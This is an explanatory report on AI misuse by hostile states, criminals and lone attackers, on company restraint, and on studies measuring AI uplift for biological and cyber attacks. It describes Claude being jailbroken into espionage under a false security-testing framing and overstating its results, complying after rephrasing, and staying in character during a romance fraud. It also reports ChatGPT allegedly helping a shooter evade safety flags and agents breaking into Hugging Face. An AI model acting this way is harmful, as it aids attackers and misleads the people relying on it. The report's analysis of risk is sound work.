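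The main calculation has weaknesses too. The tests cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved at real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look more impressive by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and was not confident in that finding.

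Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify but argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the evidence was commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it means the company under review decides how much of the evidence the public can see. A government examiner bound by secrecy could read the evidence without publishing it.

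METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research, so its findings do not establish whether the company would stop a dangerous model. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading the study that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. METR's estimate also makes six weeks of delay look shorter, since at double the old pace Anthropic makes about as much progress in three weeks as it previously made in six.

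### Why some checks held

The example of the $1 trillion company helps explain the pattern. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage was far smaller than OpenAI's value, and everyone soon knew whose agents had done it. OpenAI could expect to pay for the harm and to lose customers if it happened again. Such a company has good commercial reasons to stop and repair its systems, but much weaker reasons to prevent a harm that exceeds its value or that investigators may never trace to its model.

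Misuse by hostile states and groups often belongs in that second category, because a government's hackers try to hide which tools they used and a developer can blame them for the result. OpenAI's pauses are therefore better evidence of how companies deal with their own runaway agents than of how they deal with misuse. Anthropic's decisions on Mythos and on its model weights are more relevant, but outsiders know about them largely from Anthropic itself.

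Executives also found restraint easier when they were responding to a specific fault in one model. OpenAI could delay GPT-6.1 Astra and still hope to sell a repaired version. Anthropic's old promise to pause and Google's ban on weapons work had no end date, and each company could drop its commitment by publishing a new document. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that a company can keep an open-ended limit despite a large penalty, but Anthropic's leaders still supported the limit at the time.

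No directors or trustees are publicly known to have stopped a release that the chief executive wanted. The closest precedent is from 2023, when OpenAI's board lost a dispute over whether it could trust Sam Altman, the chief executive, because the staff took his side. OpenAI's safety committee has since gained a written power to halt a release, supported by an agreement with California's attorney general. If the committee halted the release of a model that most of the company wanted to launch, it would still need employees to accept the decision, and many of them would have money at stake.

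## What hostile states, criminals and violent individuals have done with AI

Most of what the public knows about people who use AI to harm others comes from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks of accounts that the company had disrupted by October of that year. Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

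### What the companies can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often read what a user asked for, which the police can rarely do before a crime. But it sees only part of an operation. If Anthropic finds someone writing propaganda with Claude, it may have to rely on outside researchers to learn whether anybody read it. It also cannot see what that person does with a rival's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model.

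Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to track. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that ran on victims' computers and sent requests to Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. Google later linked the malware to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments consider part of Russian military intelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have found this case in its own account records.

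The accounts that companies catch are not a fair sample of misuse, because a request for malware is easier to detect than an innocent-looking question about a future victim. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make malware or other tools for attacks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), but the share among all criminals using Claude may be lower.

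Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September 2026 report are not typical. Reporting a foiled spy ring makes the company look vigilant and supports its leaders' case for export controls. Anthropic also admits in the report that Claude helped with things it should have refused, and these admissions are more believable because the company had no commercial reason to make them.

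### Hacking by states

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming tool. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which called the group responsible GTG-1002. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

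The group chose about 30 targets, including technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its operators got Claude to take part by presenting the attacks as legitimate security tests. Claude searched for weaknesses and collected data, while people approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It also found that Claude's reports overstated its results, for instance by listing passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

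Several security researchers doubted the account. They complained mainly that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the hackers' servers, so other defenders could not look for the same group or test the attribution. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else could.

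The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is also hard to interpret. If a person carries out only ten of the hundred steps in an intrusion, those ten may still include choosing the victim and deciding which stolen password to try. The estimate does not measure how many of the break-ins the group would have managed with ordinary hacking software.

#### Russian espionage in 2026

Anthropic published technical traces with several of its 2026 cases. Of these, probably the most serious state-linked case involves a group it calls GTG-20006. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who the American and British governments say belong to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

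The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also broke into a North African government technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

AI agents did part of this work with little supervision. They checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rewrote it until the products no longer did. Defenders normally gain time by detecting a tool, because the attackers have to build another. They gain much less if the replacement is ready almost at once, but Anthropic describes this advantage for attackers as theoretical and did not measure how much time the Russians saved.

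Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July 2026. That supports Anthropic's account of the break-ins, but not its account of Claude's role in them. Midnight Blizzard was among the world's most capable hacking groups long before Claude existed, so the case is better evidence that AI speeds up skilled spies than that it enables amateurs to do the same work.

#### Students and a hacktivist

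Two other cases come closer to showing what less experienced people can do. Anthropic traced an operation against about fifty organisations to Chinese-speaking users who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They used part of their automated research to look for flaws in network equipment, and it produced more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name an agency that ordered it.

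In the other case, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them, then built a search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with a particular political movement. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so it first looked like the customers' own activity.

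According to CyberScoop's summary, Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The activist's campaign fits that description well. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which would not include people who tried the same thing and failed. None of the operations in the report depended on an entirely new technique, so the main change so far is in how many people an attack requires.

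### Weapons and biological research

Engineers working on weapons have used Claude too. Anthropic banned a small Russian team that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, without human approval. Anthropic judged that the team were freelancers, and it could not verify their claim that the defence ministry funded them. It also banned a researcher in China who had built software for deciding which air defences to attack first. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

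The biological cases are more ambiguous. Anthropic described five in which scientists had got round its regional restrictions and their work could have contributed to either medicines or weapons. It did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. The most worrying case was a project on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain or help someone create one. Anthropic's filters kept the project on its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude had provided mostly clerical help.

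In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search is more informative than the five selected cases because it gives some idea of how much of the research is ordinary. It also helps explain why Anthropic does not treat the five cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

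### Surveillance of dissidents

Autocratic governments have long employed people to read their critics' mail and social media posts. In 2026, Anthropic found mostly the same work being done with fewer employees. One Chinese operator, for example, used Claude in place of a team of analysts to compile files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, noting anything officials might use as leverage against them.

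| Who, in Anthropic's assessment | What they did with Claude | Where the model or the company fell short |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service | Designed a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write a file on any phone number without asking for a court order | The system runs on local models, so banning the account did not stop it |
| Two units associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies | Analysed 155,216 tweets, picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, and built software that harvested users' identities | Claude refused open requests for profiling but helped with much of the software |
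| Police and state security offices in Chinese cities | Wrote daily briefings on activists, asked for the route of a march in Vancouver, and named ten private citizens for "control" | Claude refused one request and then complied when the user rephrased it |
| Probably a contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Drafted messages in Syrian Arabic to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters, and translated the replies | Claude declined to help with covert interrogation but assisted with the recruitment |

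The Chinese and Iranian users mostly asked for translation, summaries and ordinary programming. A filter for dangerous knowledge will miss such requests, because the harm depends on who is asking and about whom. These are also among the clearest cases of a model making some difference, at least by saving labour. The contractor who wrote to people in Syria knew no Arabic, and the Malian consultant used Claude for most of the engineering on a national system. Both governments could presumably have hired translators and programmers instead, at greater cost.

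### Influence operations

Anthropic also described nine covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. It compared them using the Breakout Scale, whose six categories range from content that stays within one online community to content with the widest effect.

A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It supported different political sides in different countries, and Anthropic suspected it was working for paying clients. Few real readers responded, and Anthropic put the operation in Category Two. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a local radio station broadcast the material every day. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded the station in 2017.

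Most of the nine operations attracted little genuine interest, so easily produced text alone does not seem to win an audience. But Anthropic may have stopped some of them before they had time to find one.

OpenAI's cases look similar. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) devotes one chapter to what it calls China's "Cyber Special Operations" and several to other covert campaigns. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) notes that the users used tactics much older than ChatGPT.

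### Extortion and fraud

In the best-known criminal case, from the summer of 2025, one criminal used Claude Code to steal data from 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it (Anthropic, 2025). Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes how Claude helped with nearly every stage, including choosing which files to take and reading the victims' financial records to work out how much they could pay. Without AI, the criminal would have needed time or accomplices to study so many victims' accounts.

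In 2026 Anthropic found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, working in much the same way. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company into paying. A different criminal demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for another victim's data, then tried and failed to reach an unreleased version of Claude by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days.

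Fraud needs less technical skill but a lot of conversation, which chatbots can supply cheaply. A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and filled them mainly with characters played by Claude, while telling customers that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per victim.

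Users paid to keep talking, and the studio hired people for the video calls, which might otherwise have exposed the fraud. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when a user disclosed a serious illness. Hiring enough people to write so many messages would have been expensive, so AI probably mattered more to this fraud than to most of the hacking cases.

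### Terrorist and other armed groups

Most public evidence of terrorist organisations using AI concerns propaganda. By late 2023 the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism had collected more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated material shared by extremists. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State circulated videos with AI-generated newsreaders. Neither example involves using AI to plan an attack.

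Anthropic does not list terrorist organisations among the kinds of users in its September 2026 report. But members of such a group could run an open-weight model on their own computers or ask questions that looked harmless, so their absence from one company's report is weak evidence about what they do.

The report describes a weapons cell in northern Yemen, the best-documented case of possible AI use by a non-state armed group. The cell was working on a guided rocket and on longer-range missiles, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer a rocket, and assigned separate copies of the model to write code, do research and review the results. The cell hid the purpose of the work by dividing it among many conversations. Claude blocked many of the requests, but not all.

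The cell test-fired a rocket. Its members returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong, so the test apparently failed. Anthropic found no evidence that they had produced a working weapon, but found that they had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the cell. The obvious suspect is the Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen and has an established missile programme with Iranian support. The US government designates the movement as a terrorist organisation, but it has far more resources than a small terrorist group. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a small group could build a weapon with AI.

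### Individual attackers

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and avoiding surveillance, according to Mother Jones (2026). The Las Vegas sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device.

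OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already available on the internet and had warned him against illegal acts. The police established that he had asked for help but not that he needed it, and as an experienced special forces soldier he could probably have found the same information with a search engine. Neither the police nor OpenAI has said that the company noticed his account before the explosion.

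Later cases leave less doubt that a chatbot's answers reached an attacker. WCTV, a Florida television station, obtained from prosecutors the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. About three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to make his shotgun ready to fire, and ChatGPT told him. The timing suggests that he did not already know how, though a printed manual would also have told him. In Finland, a boy who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had made hundreds of queries over nearly four months, according to court documents that CNN cited.

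### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five children and a staff member at the secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

#### What OpenAI knew

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged her account because she had repeatedly described scenarios of gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's standard for reporting at the time, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm to others, and closed the account without reporting her. OpenAI later said it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy. According to the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the decision, OpenAI also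 wanted to spare people the distress of an unnecessary police visit.

Some evidence suggests that the warning was fairly specific. The families' lawsuits claim that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* cites another Mother Jones article, from September 2026, which reported that she had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall. If so, she had named a target but later chose a different one.

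Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The September article alleges that ChatGPT advised her how to word violent requests so that the company would not flag them again, and discussed how many people a shotgun might kill in a crowded room. In November the publication reported that the chatbot had called a gun magazine she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

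These allegations call for some caution. The September article does not describe its sources, as The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) pointed out. Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to alter gun parts* adds that the reporter, Mark Follman, says he has copies of the conversations. His magazine's parent organisation has disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI did not respond to journalists' requests for comment on either article.

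If the conversations are genuine, they damage OpenAI more than its decision in June does. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to report a user who had only described violence. It is much harder to defend a chatbot that helps a user evade OpenAI's safeguards a few weeks or months after the company banned her for violent content.

#### Whether a report would have helped

Nobody can know whether a call from OpenAI to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Local police already knew about Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they had taken guns from the house and later returned them, though she used different guns in the attack. Mother Jones also describes involuntary hospital stays and a long interest in violent material online. A report from OpenAI might have led the police to look again at a household they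 had stopped watching, or they might have filed it with the earlier warnings.

#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days after the shooting. According to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), the public learned of the earlier ban only when the Wall Street Journal reported it, and the police then confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI officials to Ottawa.

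By 26 February OpenAI had announced a broader rule for referring users to the police. The company may now refer someone who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and it consults mental health and behaviour specialists on difficult cases. OpenAI said it would have reported the June conversations under this rule, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It also set up direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and reviewed its past cases.

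Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). In September, Solomon's office said it was too early to call OpenAI's changes sufficient.

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco in April, and survivors later filed another 30, according to a news report on the website of Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. The government of British Columbia is also suing. The families argue that OpenAI was negligent in not warning the police and that ChatGPT was a defective product.

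### When a company should call the police

OpenAI wrote the new rule itself and can change it. California psychotherapists, by contrast, have had a legal duty since 1976, when the state's supreme court ruled in the Tarasoff case that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Canadian ministers have promised to make technology companies report threats. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that companies and their staff could be held accountable for what their AI systems do.

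The main objection to a strict duty is the number of innocent people it would expose to the police. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in early 2026. If one in a million were planning an attack, there would be 800 attackers among them. An automated filter that caught 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of everyone else would produce:

720 real attackers + about 80,000 false alarms

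Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be dangerous. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police have often mishandled the reports. He still thinks companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm.

The objection is strong against sending every flagged conversation straight to the police, but weaker in the case of Tumbler Ridge, where employees had already read the conversations and some wanted to report her. A law could require a report only after that kind of review, though companies would then need enough trained reviewers. An employee who sees only a conversation also cannot learn that the police once took guns from the user's home. Threat assessment teams, which bring together police and mental health workers, can combine the two pieces of information.

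A duty to report would also not cover conversations that nobody reads. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through an employer's plan, and OpenAI generally promises those employers not to look at what their staff type. One specialist told Mother Jones about half a dozen recent cases in which people who seemed dangerous had been using chatbots. Most involved a threat of violence at work.

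## How much AI adds to a small group's power to cause mass harm

No known attacker has used AI to kill thousands of people. The misuse that companies and journalists have documented mostly made familiar crimes cheaper or faster. But much of the case for controlling frontier models rests on the possibility that AI will let a handful of people kill on a scale that only states could manage before. The evidence about this is indirect and comes from the history of groups that tried, experiments with volunteers, and tests on simulated computer networks.

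### Motive and ability

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that killing on a large scale takes both the wish to do it and the skill, and that very few people have had both. He thinks people with the skill may even be less likely to have the wish. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner might want to kill as many people as possible but lacks the training to do more than attack a school. Amodei fears that AI will remove this protection by guiding the loner through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer who knows nothing about computers.

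As an invented example, suppose one adult in a million would kill on a vast scale if they could, and 10,000 people have the skill to do it. The expected number of people with both the motive and the skill is 0.01 if the two are unrelated, and lower if skilled people are less inclined to kill. If AI gave ten million people the skill, the first figure would rise to ten.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general version of the argument. He asks readers to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the materials. Bostrom thinks individuals would then have destroyed many cities out of ideology, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard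 to produce, which he regards as good luck.

Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and expects any large population to contain some. The more damage an attack does, the less easy it has to be for these people to become a serious danger. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to collapse within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

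His hypothesis is that technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. In reply, the astronomer Milan Ćirković has suggested that societies could instead shrink the apocalyptic residual by deradicalising people.

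Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and was writing about technology in general, so his argument alone gives no reason to think that AI is the technology he fears. That depends on whether a lack of skill is what has stopped people from causing mass harm, and on how much of that skill a model can provide.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of the first point, because it had the motive and far more resources than a lone attacker. It spent years trying to kill with biological weapons and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody with them.

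Much of what outsiders know about these attempts comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study led by a former US Navy secretary. The researchers interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned them in detail about the biological programme, because they were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. The interviews rely on what the leaders remembered, or chose to tell, more than a decade later.

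Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. According to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its recruits included scientists, engineers and doctors, and the head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, while others staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing their purpose.

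The cult's aims grew more violent over time. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would help avert. Later he taught that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. He ordered the first biological weapons after the cult ran in the 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes.

Between 1990 and 1993, members released large quantities of material around Tokyo, including near the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Some accidentally exposed themselves but did not become ill. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured many hundreds more.

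#### Why the biological programme failed

Lack of skill was one cause. When Danzig presented the study, he said that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought a properly trained person could make chemical weapons by following a recipe. The cult's chief biologist had worked with viruses and had little experience with bacteria. Bleek lists several other obstacles and thinks that if the cult had overcome one, another would probably have stopped it.

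The way the cult was run harmed its weapons work just as much. Danzig and colleagues found that secrecy cut it off from people with the skills it needed, and that its hierarchy helped to start the weapons programmes but then distorted them. Asahara's interest moved from one project to the next, and his followers looked into plasma guns and earthquake machines and bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. Police pressure also disrupted the work, sometimes by accident. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled weapons facilities that the police did not know existed.

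This supports Amodei's claim that a lack of skill protects the public. It fits less well with his idea that educated people seldom want to kill, since doctors and scientists joined the cult and some took part in its attacks. In a group, a person who wants to kill can direct others who have the skill to do it.

It is also unclear whether a good chatbot would have made the programme succeed. It could have pointed out mistakes, but the cult might have ignored its advice, since in 1990 members released the material even though the cult's own tests had found no effect. Bleek warns, however, that a more competent group could do better, and that Aum kept trying after each failure.

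#### How rarely others have tried

Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and release anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001. The letters killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government biodefence researcher, had sent them, but he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker had training that very few people share. In a cruder attack in 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made about 750 people ill but killed nobody. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda sought both nuclear and biological weapons, but he knows of no non-state group that has ever possessed a nuclear weapon.

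Attempts may be so rare because hardly anyone wants to cause mass harm. But some people may never have started because they saw no chance of success, and they could change their minds if the work became easier. After his failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### Trials with volunteers

Researchers have to compare people who have a chatbot with similar people who don't to measure what it adds. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a working laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind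 and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

The participants worked alone on five tasks, four hours a day for eight weeks. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

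The main test was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest advantage was in growing cells, which 68.8 per cent managed, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. On average, the AI group did so about six days sooner.

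Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. If their model is sound, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter, had no effect or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

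The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the rates observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

How people used the models may be more informative than the headline result. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but on the hardest design task the models often gave wrong answers that novices could not recognise as wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI heavily were no better at growing cells than people who used it lightly, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Although the models rarely helped people to finish, they did help them to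 get started, since the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

It is hard to say how this applies to a real attacker. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and free supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain in secret. They also never had to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, might have some training and could use a newer model. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

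#### Developers' own studies

Developers have mostly measured whether a model helps people answer questions or write plans, which is cheaper than running a laboratory for two months. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had a version of GPT-4 without its usual refusals. The PhDs with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

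Anthropic found a larger effect the following year. It gave small groups up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about two and a half times as much. Amodei probably had results like this in mind when he wrote that models in mid-2025 might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He also argues that sceptics keep falling back on new objections, saying in 2023 that a chatbot offered nothing beyond a Google search and later that it could not help with the whole process.

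A person can copy a correct step from a chatbot without being able to perform it, which may be why Anthropic found a much clearer effect on the scores of written plans than Hong and colleagues found on laboratory work. Amodei worries that AI will also help trained people do more damage, and a trial with beginners provides little evidence about a group like Aum, whose leading members had scientific degrees.

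### Attacks on computer networks

A computer attack needs no laboratory skill, so a model can carry out much of it without a capable operator. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. To take over one range, which represents a company's network, a model has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert many hours.

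With a fixed amount of computing, a 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Models got further when the institute let them run for longer. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

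These targets were easier than many real ones. Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, it lacked common security products, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. It also did not compare people working with and without the model, so the results do not measure uplift directly. But if a model can finish an attack by itself, the gain is probably largest for the least skilled users, because a professional team could have taken over a weakly defended network anyway.

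Amodei is less worried about cyberattacks than about biological attacks, because he thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. A criminal who takes over a company's network can steal its data or stop its work. To kill large numbers of people, an attacker would have to disable something like a power grid or many hospitals and keep them disabled until backup systems failed.

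### An invented estimate

Even a modest improvement can have a large effect if it applies to every step of a long task. The following estimate shows how, but every starting figure in it is made up. Imagine that 200 people or groups a year seriously try to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon. Each has to complete five steps, with a one in ten chance at each, so the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000:

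200 × (0.1)⁵ = 200 × 0.00001 = 0.002 expected successes a year

At that rate, one attack would succeed about every 500 years. Now suppose that AI multiplies the chance at each step by 1.4, the estimate from the laboratory trial, and that the steps are independent:

1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4, and 0.002 × 5.4 ≈ 0.011 expected successes a year

The table repeats the calculation with the two ends of the trial's interval.

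| Effect of AI on each step | Effect on the whole attack | Expected successes a year | Average time between successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No change | 0.002 | 500 years |
| × 0.74 | × 0.2 | 0.0004 | About 2,250 years |
| × 1.4 | × 5.4 | 0.011 | About 93 years |
| × 2.62 | × 123 | 0.25 | About 4 years |

If each success killed a million people, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year without AI to about 11,000 under the middle estimate, although in most years nobody would die. Small probabilities can therefore justify expensive precautions. But the range in the table is too wide to serve as a forecast, because the same trial is compatible with AI making attacks rarer or more than a hundred times as frequent.

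#### Why the steps are probably not independent

Steps in an attack are independent if succeeding at one doesn't change the odds of succeeding at the next. Real attackers differ in patience, money and talent, so someone who manages one difficult step is more likely to manage another. If only ten of 100 attackers can do the hardest step, and those ten can already do everything else, helping the other 90 with the easier steps would produce no additional attacks.

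Hong and colleagues found little sign in their data that AI's gains on separate tasks compound. If AI multiplied the chance of completing each of the three core tasks by 1.4 and the tasks were independent, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.7. Their model-based estimate was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

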